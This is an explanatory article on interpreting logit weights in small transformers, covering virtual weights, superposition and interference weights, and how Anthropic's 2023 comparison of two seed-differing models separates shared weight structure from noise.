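# Interpreting logit weights across models: telling real weight structure from spurious patterns

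## Logit weights, superposition and what two networks have in common

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or sometimes a single byte. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, often want to know how one part affects the logits. They can find this out without running the model on any text, by multiplying together the weights that lie between the part and the output. The product contains one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers are the part's logit weights. For example, a part that responds to Arabic script should have large positive logit weights for the tokens that spell Arabic.

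A vocabulary has thousands or tens of thousands of tokens, every part of the model has a logit weight for each of them, and most of those weights have no obvious purpose. One way to sort them is to train a second model that differs only in its seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, and see which weights match. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried this in October 2023, a few weights matched and most looked like noise. The two models may do the same job in different ways, or most of the weights may do nothing and be a by-product of how networks store more information than they have room for.

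### From token to logit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as a running sum. Each input token selects a vector from an embedding matrix. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the outcome by an output matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

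No layer overwrites the stream; each only adds to it. At the end the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits, and since multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, the logits split up by component:

$$\text{logits} = W_U x_0 + \sum_{\ell} W_U\, \text{attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell} W_U\, \text{mlp}_\ell$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedded input token, and $\text{attn}_\ell$ and $\text{mlp}_\ell$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $\ell$ added. The equation leaves out a normalisation step, discussed below. Each term is a list of direct contributions, one for each candidate token's score.

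### Virtual weights

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, applied the same reasoning to any two parts of the model. Suppose an early layer writes to the residual stream through the matrix $W_O^1$ and a later layer reads from it through $W_I^2$. The product

$$W_I^2\, W_O^1$$

has one entry for each pair of neurons, and that entry is the effective weight from the earlier neuron to the later one, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these entries virtual weights. The model's files do not contain them. The files contain the two factors, and the virtual weights are what the factors amount to. (Vectors are columns here and in what follows, so a product runs from right to left, input first.)

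The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The product $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, fully determines its behaviour, and the model can at best approximate how often each token follows another. In larger models the same product remains as a direct path from input token to output logit, and it often handles pairs that no general grammatical rule would cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

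With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. If the residual stream has 768 dimensions, a size the 2021 paper typically used, the factors $W_U$ and $W_E$ together hold about 77 million numbers. There are thus about 33 times as many virtual weights as parameters in the two factors, so training cannot set each virtual weight independently. Changing a parameter to improve one entry changes many others. Many neurons also share the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below therefore outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one, and they have to communicate with about as many neurons above.

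The same paper contains examples of entries that nobody would have designed. An attention head uses one set of matrices to determine where it attends and another to determine what it copies. Because of this factored form, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This defect is specific to attention heads. Superposition, discussed later in this section, is a separate cause of unwanted entries, but in both cases a small number of parameters generates a large table, and some of its entries are useless.

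### The logit weight of a feature

Neurons make poor units for this kind of analysis because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, therefore replaced the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer with features, which are directions in the space of neuron activations, each meant to stand for one concept. They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Writing $a$ for the list of neuron activations at one position,

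$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (512 numbers, of total length 1), $f_i$ is how active the feature is at this position, and $b$ is a constant.

From here the logit weight takes three steps. The MLP output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ carries the feature into the residual stream, where it contributes $f_i W_{\text{out}} d_i$. Next comes layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain and adds a learned constant. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, a projection $\Pi$. The gains form a diagonal matrix. Only the division by $\sigma$ depends on the input, and if one treats $\sigma$ as a constant, the gains and the division combine into a single diagonal matrix $L$. Finally the unembedding turns the result into logits. The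 part that does not depend on the text is

$$\ell_i = W_U\, L\, \Pi\, W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

and this is the list of logit weights of feature $i$, one number per vocabulary token. It is a row of virtual weights whose far end happens to be the output. Bricken and colleagues write vectors as rows, so in their paper the same product appears in the opposite order, $d_i W_{down}\, \pi L\, W_{unembed}$.

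Treating $\sigma$ as a constant affects only how strongly a feature favours tokens at a given position, not which tokens it favours, because the true $\sigma$ there is a single number that divides everything. However, $\sigma$ differs between positions, and it makes paths through different normalisation steps hard to compare. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the 2026 study that measured these weights in a trained transformer, avoids the approximation by using a transformer with no normalisation, in which every path is a fixed product of matrices.

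The depth of the model matters more. In a one-layer transformer, no layers come between the MLP and the output, so a feature has only a direct effect on the output. In a deeper model, later layers also read what the feature writes and can transform it in any way, but the logit weight covers only the direct effect.

There is also a freedom in the numbers themselves. Softmax gives token $t$ the probability

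$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

where $z_t$ is its logit. Add the same constant $c$ to every logit, and the numerator and the denominator both grow by a factor of $e^c$, which cancels. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 5, 4 and 3. A feature that raised every token's logit by 3 would have no effect on the predictions whatever. So a logit weight of zero has no meaning of its own, and one has to choose a zero point. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's logit weights so that the median is zero. A positive weight then means that the feature favours the token more than it favours the typical token, and a negative weight the reverse.

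Even a correct logit weight may exaggerate a feature's effect. The feature may never be active enough for its weights to matter, or it may be active only where other features have already made the token so unlikely that raising its logit changes nothing. Treating the normalisation as linear may also be a poor approximation. Bricken and colleagues raise all of these possibilities and tested them for the features they examined closely by setting each feature to zero on real text (ablation) and measuring how the predictions changed. The results agreed with the large logit weights. This is good evidence about the large weights of a few hand-picked features, but it tells us little about the thousands of smaller weights.

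### Why raw parameters do not line up

We can't compare two trained networks by subtracting one set of parameters from the other, because many different sets of parameters compute exactly the same function.

The neurons of an MLP layer have no natural order. If neurons 5 and 90 trade places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list, and suppose we replace the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with $P W_{\text{in}}$ and the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}} P^\top$. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so reordering before it gives the same result as reordering after it. The two changes then cancel because $P^\top P$ is the identity. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count $10^{3498}$ such reorderings for a modest network with three layers of 512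 neurons, compared with an estimated $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. The seed alone determines which ordering a training run arrives at.

The residual stream has even more freedom. No nonlinear function acts on its individual coordinates, so, as Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021, we can rotate the whole stream. For a rotation $R$, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the right. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, each reading matrix receives the same input as before. Neuron activations can't be rotated this way, because applying ReLU after the rotation gives a different result from applying it before.

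Whether the rotation is exact depends on the normalisation. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting the mean. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so it leaves this divisor unchanged. *ARO* (2026) uses this to derive an exact symmetry of the whole transformer, provided that every matrix that touches the stream is rotated together. However, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and a rotation mixes the coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains stay in place and are sufficiently distinct, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates survive; with standard layer normalisation, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip all the signs at once. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) recovers the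 full set of rotations by folding the gains into the neighbouring matrices and rewriting layer normalisation as RMSNorm with a centring step that can also be folded away. The two results are compatible because they describe the same network with different parameters. The difference hardly matters for comparing seeds, because reorderings alone are enough to make coordinate 17 in one model unrelated to coordinate 17 in the other.

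Two models are not necessarily related by a rotation, but *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the strong claim that trained transformers of the same architecture do compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. The paper studies small models, from a two-layer transformer up to Pythia-70m, a public language model with 70 million parameters. It limits the claim to activations. Its search for a matching set of parameters failed because each MLP and attention component has several parameter settings that give the same outputs for the same inputs.

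### What does line up

The text and the vocabulary are the same in both models without any alignment. Researchers can run the same documents through both and compare activations position by position. Token 4,000, for example, is the same string in both, so the entries in their lists of logit weights are already in the same order.

The hidden symmetries, moreover, drop out of a logit weight altogether. Reorder the neurons with $P$ and rotate the stream with $R$ (the normalisation folded away as above), and the feature's direction becomes $P d_i$. Its logit weights become

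$$(W_U R^\top)(R\, W_{\text{out}} P^\top)(P\, d_i) = W_U W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

which is what they were. A good deal follows from this little cancellation. If two models disagree about a feature's logit weights, neither a different order of neurons nor a rotated residual stream can be the reason. Either the two features are not really the same feature, or the models differ in what they compute along this path.

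Finding the same feature in both models is a matter of comparing activations. The usual tool is the Pearson correlation. For two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ with means $\bar u$ and $\bar v$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. It is the activation correlation of two features when $t$ runs over positions in a text, and their logit-weight correlation when $t$ runs over the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues computed the activation correlation over 40,960,000 tokens and took the feature in the second model with the highest value as the counterpart of the feature in the first. The formula subtracts the mean, so the arbitrary zero point of the logit weights doesn't affect $r$. Overall scale doesn't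 affect it either, which is useful because a feature's scale is partly a matter of convention.

In vision research, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used this method in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers from different random starting points and correlated their units over the same images. They chose correlation because it ignores the scale of activations. When they matched each unit in one network to its most correlated unit in another, the best pairs in the first layer correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Some units appeared in every network, while others appeared in only one. Requiring one-to-one matches left some units with almost unrelated partners. Li and colleagues suggest this is because one network might use six units for a subject, such as faces, where another uses five. Ainsworth and colleagues, who wanted to merge networks rather than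 interpret them, matched units either by their activations or directly by their weights and found that the two worked about equally well.

The Pearson correlation averages over all entries, so many irrelevant entries can hide a few important ones. Suppose that, in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, ten have a logit weight of 5 in both models and the rest have a weight of 0. Then add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight, independently in each model. The correlation is only about 0.20, even though the models agree on everything except the noise. Two models with a low logit-weight correlation can therefore still agree completely on the weights that matter, and one has to look at the individual tokens to find out whether they do.

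### Four features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for why trained networks have noise in their weights, even though training could have removed it, is superposition. This means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, overlapping features are seldom active together and the overlap does little harm.

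Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to draw. The network receives a list $x$ of feature values, squeezes it into fewer dimensions through a matrix $W$, and tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The network had to represent five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions.

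That arrangement makes a good worked example. Let the features be equally important, drop the fifth, and set $b$ to zero. Features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions along one axis, and features 3 and 4 in opposite directions along the other. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table of virtual weights from features to features is $U = W^\top W$:

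$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \mathbf{-1} & 0 & 0 \\ \mathbf{-1} & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & \mathbf{-1} \\ 0 & 0 & \mathbf{-1} & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network's task is to reproduce each feature, so the four entries of 1 on the diagonal are the wanted weights. The four entries of −1, in bold, are interference, because they link unrelated features.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Then $Ux$ is $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, ReLU sets the −1 to zero, and the output is correct. Features 1 and 3 together give $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, and ReLU again produces the correct output. The output is wrong when features 1 and 2 are both fully active, because their directions cancel, making $h$ and every output zero. If each feature is active on a fifth of inputs, independently of the others, both features in a given opposite pair are active on 4% of inputs.

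Setting the four bold entries of $U$ to zero would leave the outputs for single features unchanged and make the outputs for features 1 and 2 together correct. Each of these weights is therefore irrelevant on most inputs and harmful on a few, which is what the term interference weight means. However, the four entries cannot all be zero here, because a table that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2, and the ideal table, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, has rank 4.

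ReLU is what makes the bargain worth it. For a purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into a penalty for features that the network fails to represent and a penalty for overlap:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance. With every importance at 1, the four-feature arrangement has a loss of 0 from missing features and 4 from overlap. Keeping only two features at right angles gives a loss of 2 from the missing ones and 0 from overlap, so a linear network does better to drop two features. With ReLU and one active feature at a time, the second sum contains $\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$ instead, so negative overlap adds no loss. The four-feature arrangement then has a total loss of 0, compared with 2 for the two-feature one, so superposition is better. At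 90% sparsity, the toy network of Elhage and colleagues represented all five features in a pentagon, where neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of about 0.31. ReLU does not remove positive overlap by itself, so a network needs a negative bias $b$ to suppress it.

The example also shows in miniature what two seeds can and cannot change. Rotate $W$ by 45 degrees:

$$RW = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

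All eight parameters change, but $(RW)^\top (RW) = W^\top R^\top R W = W^\top W$, so every entry of $U$ stays the same, including the interference. A second network might instead pair feature 1 with feature 3, and feature 2 with feature 4. This solution would be equally good, but no rotation of $W$ produces it. The diagonal of $U$ would stay the same, while the entries of −1 would move.

Elhage and colleagues used $W$ to model how a network stores features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, later read the same equations as a model of weights, with $U$ as the virtual weights of a very small circuit. They add that superposition affects the logit weights in *Towards Monosemanticity* twice, because features outnumber neurons in the MLP and then have to share the even smaller residual stream. The output also has no ReLU to remove the resulting interference.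 Softmax partly compensates, because a token with a very low logit keeps a probability near zero even if interference changes the logit slightly, but interference on a plausible token will shift the predictions.

### Superposition of weights

In the four-feature network, each feature only has to reproduce itself, but real layers compute new features from old ones. Chris Olah sketched this general case in a short note on "weight superposition" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Suppose an input layer and an output layer each have their features in superposition. Input feature $j$ has direction $p_j$, and output feature $i$ has direction $q_i$. If the network had room for every feature, there would be an ideal weight $W^*_{ij}$ from each input feature to each output feature. The actual network has only a small matrix $W$ between the two layers. For $W$ to act like the ideal weights,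 $q_i^\top W p_j$ should equal $W^*_{ij}$ for every pair.

Olah's proposal is that each ideal weight goes into $W$ as a small pattern of its own:

$$W \simeq \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\; q_i \otimes p_j$$

The tensor product $q_i \otimes p_j$ is the matrix that one gets by multiplying every entry of $q_i$ with every entry of $p_j$. It responds to input in the direction $p_j$ and writes in the direction $q_i$. All the patterns lie on top of each other in one matrix, and reading a single weight back out picks up some of the others:

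$$q_i^\top W p_j = \sum_{k,l} W^*_{kl}\,(q_i \cdot q_k)(p_j \cdot p_l)$$

If the directions have length 1, the term with $k = i$ and $l = j$ is the wanted weight. Every other term is leakage from another ideal weight, scaled by the overlap of the output features times the overlap of the input features.

On this account, a strong real weight leaks most into weights that share its input or output feature. Suppose the ideal weight between two features is 5, and another pair has an input feature that overlaps with the first pair's by 0.3 and an output feature that overlaps by 0.2. The second pair picks up a virtual weight of 5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.3. If the two pairs have the same output feature, the output overlap is 1 and the leakage is 1.5. A feature with a strong real connection to one token would therefore tend to acquire spurious connections to the tokens closest to it in the unembedding,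 even if they are unrelated in meaning.

Olah also noticed that overlap between features always seems to do harm, while weights appear able to interfere constructively, since two negative overlaps multiply to a positive one. Suppose that both layers use the four-feature arrangement and the circuit copies each feature to itself. The weight from feature 1 to feature 1 and the weight from feature 2 to feature 2 have input and output overlaps of −1 each, so their overlap as weights is +1. They have the same pattern in $W$, so one stored number represents both without any loss.

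The same case exposes a weakness in the formula. Features 1 and 2 each contribute 1 to the shared number, so the sum is 2, but copying requires it to be 1. The May 2023 note presented the whole account as preliminary, and two years later Olah and colleagues withdrew part of it. Their example is a pair of features that share a single dimension as opposites and that the network must both multiply by two. A shared weight of 2 is enough, but the sum would give 4. They now suspect that the rule for combining ideal weights is often not a sum, and in some cases is closer to taking the largest value. Weights between crowded features would still have to overlap, but the overlap might be harder to undo. Compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements, needs each measurement to be a weighted sum of the unknowns. If a network's parameters are not weighted sums of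 its ideal weights, the standard recovery methods do not apply.

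## October 2023: two transformers compared token by token

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained two small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each had one layer, 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They mostly studied transformer A, and used transformer B to test whether A's features were specific to A.

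The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders of matching sizes for both transformers. The comparison uses the autoencoders with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons in each transformer. They trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, but did not use the same tokens for both. A difference between two matched features can therefore come from the transformers or from the autoencoders.

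A had 168 unusable features that never fired in 100 million examples, and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. For each of the rest, Bricken and colleagues looked for the feature in B with the highest activation correlation. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search among neurons. Features had an advantage because a search through 4,096 candidates tends to find a better match than a search through 512, but individual cases also favor features. A's feature for Hebrew correlates at 0.92 with its partner in B, but at only 0.1 with the most similar of the neurons in A that it is made from.

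### The Arabic-script pair

One feature in A responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share rises from 25% at the feature's weakest activations to 98% above an activation of 5. The most similar feature in B also responds to Arabic script, if anything a little more cleanly at low activations. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91.

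The logit weights of A's feature form two groups. Most tokens have weights near zero, while a much smaller group, made up of Arabic characters and pieces of them, has large positive weights. The tokenizer splits many Arabic characters into two bytes, and the most common first bytes are in the smaller group. The logit weights of B's feature form the same two groups.

The scatter plot shows each vocabulary token as a point, with its logit weight in one model on the horizontal axis and its logit weight in the other on the vertical axis. If the models agreed on everything, the points would lie along a rising line. Instead, the plot shows a round central cloud, in which the two weights are almost unrelated, and a separate group at the top right, where the Arabic tokens are. The correlation over the whole vocabulary is 0.23.

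As a control, Bricken and colleagues also plotted the Arabic feature against the most similar neuron in A, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The Arabic tokens stand clearly apart from the rest along the feature's axis but not along the neuron's, where some have negative weights. Loosely related units therefore do not always produce the shared group at the top right. The Hebrew and DNA features show the same pattern as the Arabic pair. Each has an activation correlation of 0.92 with its partner in B, and its favoured tokens (strings such as AGT, for DNA) form their own group in both models.

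The paper's hypothesis is that the cloud, the plot's central mode, corresponds to "weight interference". Under this hypothesis, the model might do best with all those weights at zero but can't set them to zero because each feature shares its space with others. Olah had sketched this idea, called weight superposition, in Anthropic's updates five months earlier. He and his colleagues credit Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the paper, with discovering these plots and recognizing what they might mean. In 2025, Olah's group reproduced the same shape in a toy model whose correct weights are known.

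### How two models can agree at a correlation of 0.23

A correlation of 0.23 may not mean disagreement, because noise can hide even perfect agreement, as in the earlier example of ten favoured tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000. The general formula shows what the correlation depends on.

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the vocabulary has a wanted logit weight of $m$ in both models, and that every other token has a wanted weight of zero. Each model then adds its own independent noise, with standard deviation $s$, to every weight. The noise is independent, so it contributes nothing to the covariance, which comes entirely from the split between favoured and ordinary tokens:

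$$\text{cov} = \alpha m^2 - (\alpha m)^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,m^2$$

The variance in each model is this same quantity plus the noise variance $s^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$r = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,m^2}{s^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,m^2}$$

If the feature favours 1% of the vocabulary, $r$ equals 0.23 when $m$ is about $5.5s$. The favoured tokens are then five and a half standard deviations above the middle of the cloud, which is easy to see on a plot. These figures are illustrative and not fitted to the paper's data. Favouring 2% of the vocabulary at a height of $3.9s$ would also give 0.23, and so would a weak similarity between the models with no favoured group. Ruling out that last case requires looking at the plot.

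The correlation also depends heavily on how many tokens a feature favours. With $m$ fixed at $5.5s$, the expected correlation is 0.03 for a feature that favours 0.1% of the vocabulary and 0.59 for one that favours 5%, even though the models agree equally well in both cases. The features with the lowest logit-weight correlations are therefore not necessarily the ones that differ most between seeds.

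In the same illustration, suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, of which 100 are favoured, the noise is normally distributed, and we set a threshold at half the favoured height, $2.75s$. In a single model, nearly all the favoured tokens exceed the threshold, but so do about 30 of the other 9,900 by chance. If we keep only tokens that exceed it in both models, about 99 favoured tokens remain, and the expected number of others falls below 0.1. Comparing two seeds therefore filters for large weights very well, provided that the noise is independent between seeds.

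For features with a high logit weight on only one token, the logit-weight correlation is nearly useless. Bricken and colleagues found widespread gaps between activation correlation and logit-weight correlation, the most dramatic in a pair of features with an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative logit-weight correlation. Both features fire mainly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLoS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that follows. The full stop is the only token with a high logit weight in both models, and all the others lie in the cloud.

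If one favoured token in a vocabulary of 10,000 has a height of $10s$, the expected correlation is only about 0.01. Chance alone moves a correlation over 10,000 independent points up or down by about the same amount, so the result would be negative roughly one time in six even if the two models agreed perfectly about what follows "pone". Independent noise is therefore enough to explain a slightly negative correlation, but it could not produce a strongly negative one, which would need another explanation.

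### Base64, where the two groups run together

Arabic script is an easy case because a token either belongs to it or doesn't. Base64, which encodes arbitrary data as text using only letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash, is harder. The base64 feature in A has a partner in B with an activation correlation of 0.85, and both have a second group of strongly favoured tokens that are typical of base64. However, no gap separates that group from the main heap. The right-hand side of the heap contains tokens that are slightly typical of base64, and the weights rise gradually from there.

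Bricken and colleagues explain this with the token "fr", which can be a fragment of base64 but is also a common abbreviation for French. Any token made of English letters has some chance of appearing in a base64 string. If other paths through the model already give "fr" a fairly high score, the base64 feature has less to add, so the right weight for the token may be small. Intermediate weights of many sizes can therefore be useful, and many of them fall in the same range as the noise.

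The two-seed filter fails when the wanted weight for a token is only $1s$, because a threshold of $2.75s$ removes it along with the noise, and a lower threshold lets noise through. More seeds would help in principle, since the average of nine models has a third of the noise of one model, again assuming that the noise is independent. Even then, a wanted weight of $1s$ would be only three standard deviations from zero, and in a vocabulary of 10,000 about 13 unwanted tokens would get that high by chance. Olah and colleagues regard this overlap between wanted and unwanted weights as a critical part of why interference is hard to deal with. If the unwanted weights were always the small ones, one could ignore small weights.

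A second base64 feature in A shows how easily one could mistake meaningful weights for noise and discard them. One feature fires mostly on letters in base64 and the other mostly on single digits. They favour largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower weights for digits. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so "89" becomes one token rather than "8" followed by "9", and the token after a single digit can't be another digit. The low weights therefore improve the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues could explain this only because they knew how the tokenizer works.

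### Counting tokens by how often they matter

The logit-weight correlation counts every vocabulary token once, however rarely it appears after the feature fires. What the researchers wanted was the effect a feature actually has on the probabilities. They considered ablating every feature at every position in a text and comparing the results between models, but this would have been expensive. Their cheaper substitute was the attribution score. At position $j$, they multiply the feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that really comes next:

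$$A_i(j) = f_i(j)\;\ell_i(t_{j+1})$$

Doing this over a random sample of positions gives a list for each feature. The attribution similarity between two features is the correlation between their lists.

The score approximates a standard method, activation times gradient. Treating the normalisation as fixed, the effect of a slightly stronger feature on the log-probability of the next token $y$ is

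$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial f_i} = \ell_i(y) - \sum_k p_k\,\ell_i(k)$$

The attribution score keeps the first term and drops the second, which is the average logit weight under the model's current token probabilities. In the middle of a long Arabic passage, where nearly all the probability is already on Arabic tokens, the two terms are about equal. Strengthening the feature slightly then changes almost nothing, even though the attribution score is still large.

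Across the features, attribution similarity correlated quite highly with activation similarity. Features that fire in the same places in the two models also tend to favour the tokens that follow. Bricken and colleagues concluded that activation correlation is a good proxy for both kinds of similarity, at least in these one-layer models.

This result isn't guaranteed by the way the score is built, although it looks as if it might be. Two features that are silent on nearly all text, and active in the same few places, already have lists full of matching zeros. Imagine, though, that the weights for the following tokens were pure noise, independent in each model and averaging zero. At the active positions the scores would then disagree in sign half the time, and the correlation would be near zero even with identical activations. If instead the following tokens are all favoured ones, with weights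 of $5.5s$ plus noise, the correlation comes to about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2} = \frac{5.5^2}{5.5^2+1} \approx 0.97$$

The same imaginary pair of features has a logit-weight correlation of 0.23 and an attribution similarity of 0.97. The values differ because 99% of the points in the correlation are tokens that the feature does not favour, whereas attribution similarity uses only tokens that actually occur.

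The attribution score excludes any token that never follows the feature, whatever its logit weight. High attribution similarity is good evidence that the large, useful weights are similar in two models, but it doesn't explain why the other weights differ.

### A transformer with shuffled weights

Text is highly structured, and a dictionary trained on a network's activations might pick up that structure even if the network did nothing interesting with it. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of transformer A's weight matrices, then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

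Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. In an automated test, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of its activations, then used the explanation to predict activations on new text. A feature that fires every time a particular token appears is very easy to explain, and the shuffled model's features still had a higher median score than the real model's.

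Logit weights clearly distinguished the two models. In this test, Claude received the same explanation and 100 tokens, half chosen at random and half from the feature's most favoured, and judged which ones could plausibly come next. Guessing would score 50%. The median score was 74% for A's features, 53% for its neurons and 50% for the shuffled model. The test is fair because the autoencoder is given no information about what the rest of the network does with a feature, so if the favoured tokens make sense given where the feature fires, that agreement must come from the trained weights.

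The control affects how to interpret the comparison of seeds. Activations in both models depend on the same text, so two features for the token "span" would correlate almost perfectly even if both networks were random, a worry that researchers took up in 2025 and 2026. The shared group of Arabic tokens in the logit weights is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the activation correlation. But there was only one shuffled transformer, so the experiment gives no baseline for how similar two shuffled ones would look. It also doesn't show what the central cloud is made of, because a product of shuffled matrices should give a cloud too.

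### What else could make the cloud

The best argument for interference is that all 4,096 features reach the vocabulary through a residual stream of 128 dimensions, so their logit weights cannot vary independently. If a feature's output points towards the unembedding vectors of the Arabic tokens, its weights on all other tokens depend on how much that direction overlaps with their unembedding vectors.

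A rough calculation gives the size of this overlap. In 128 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09. Suppose all unembedding vectors have the same length, and the feature's output has a cosine of 0.5 with those of the favoured tokens and is random with respect to the rest. The favoured group is then about 5.7 standard deviations above the middle of the cloud. I chose the 0.5 for convenience, and real unembedding vectors are far from random, but a narrow residual stream is enough to produce a cloud of about the right relative size.

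Overlap may explain where the cloud comes from, but not why training tolerates it. For the "pone" pair, Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model "may simply not care" what a feature does to tokens that other paths have already made implausible. The arithmetic of softmax supports them. If we remove feature $i$ at one position and hold the normalisation fixed, the log-probability of the next token $y$ changes by

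$$\Delta \log p_y = -f_i\,\ell_i(y) - \log \sum_k p_k\, e^{-f_i \ell_i(k)}$$

Every token other than $y$ affects the loss only through the sum, in proportion to its probability. Suppose the feature raises a token's logit by 3 and the token still has a probability of one in a million. Removing the feature cuts that probability by 95% but changes the sum by less than a millionth, so training does almost nothing to correct such a weight.

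Taken together, though, the weights in the cloud do slightly worsen the model's predictions. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies a token's odds by 2.7, while lowering it by 1 only divides them by 2.7, so noise that averages zero still increases the total probability of the implausible tokens. If their total probability would be 1% without noise, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 logit raises it to about 1.6%. Suppression by other paths is therefore more a part of the interference hypothesis than an alternative to it, since crowding produces the weights and competition from other paths limits the harm they do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later documented large weights of this sort that other paths reliably outweigh.

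An imperfect dictionary is a more serious rival explanation. The activation correlation depends on the autoencoder's encoder, which detects a feature, while the logit weights depend on its decoder, which holds the feature's direction. Errors in the decoder would therefore add noise to the logit weights without changing the activation correlation. In Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), which repeated the main experiment on a different one-layer model, the median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5. Nanda finds this reasonable because the best direction for detecting a feature has to avoid its neighbours, but it means that detecting a feature well doesn't guarantee an accurate decoder.

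Nanda also noticed that his model had 2,048 neurons feeding a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct cannot affect the output. The proportion is the same in transformers A and B. The training doesn't favour the remaining quarter, which determines the logit weights.

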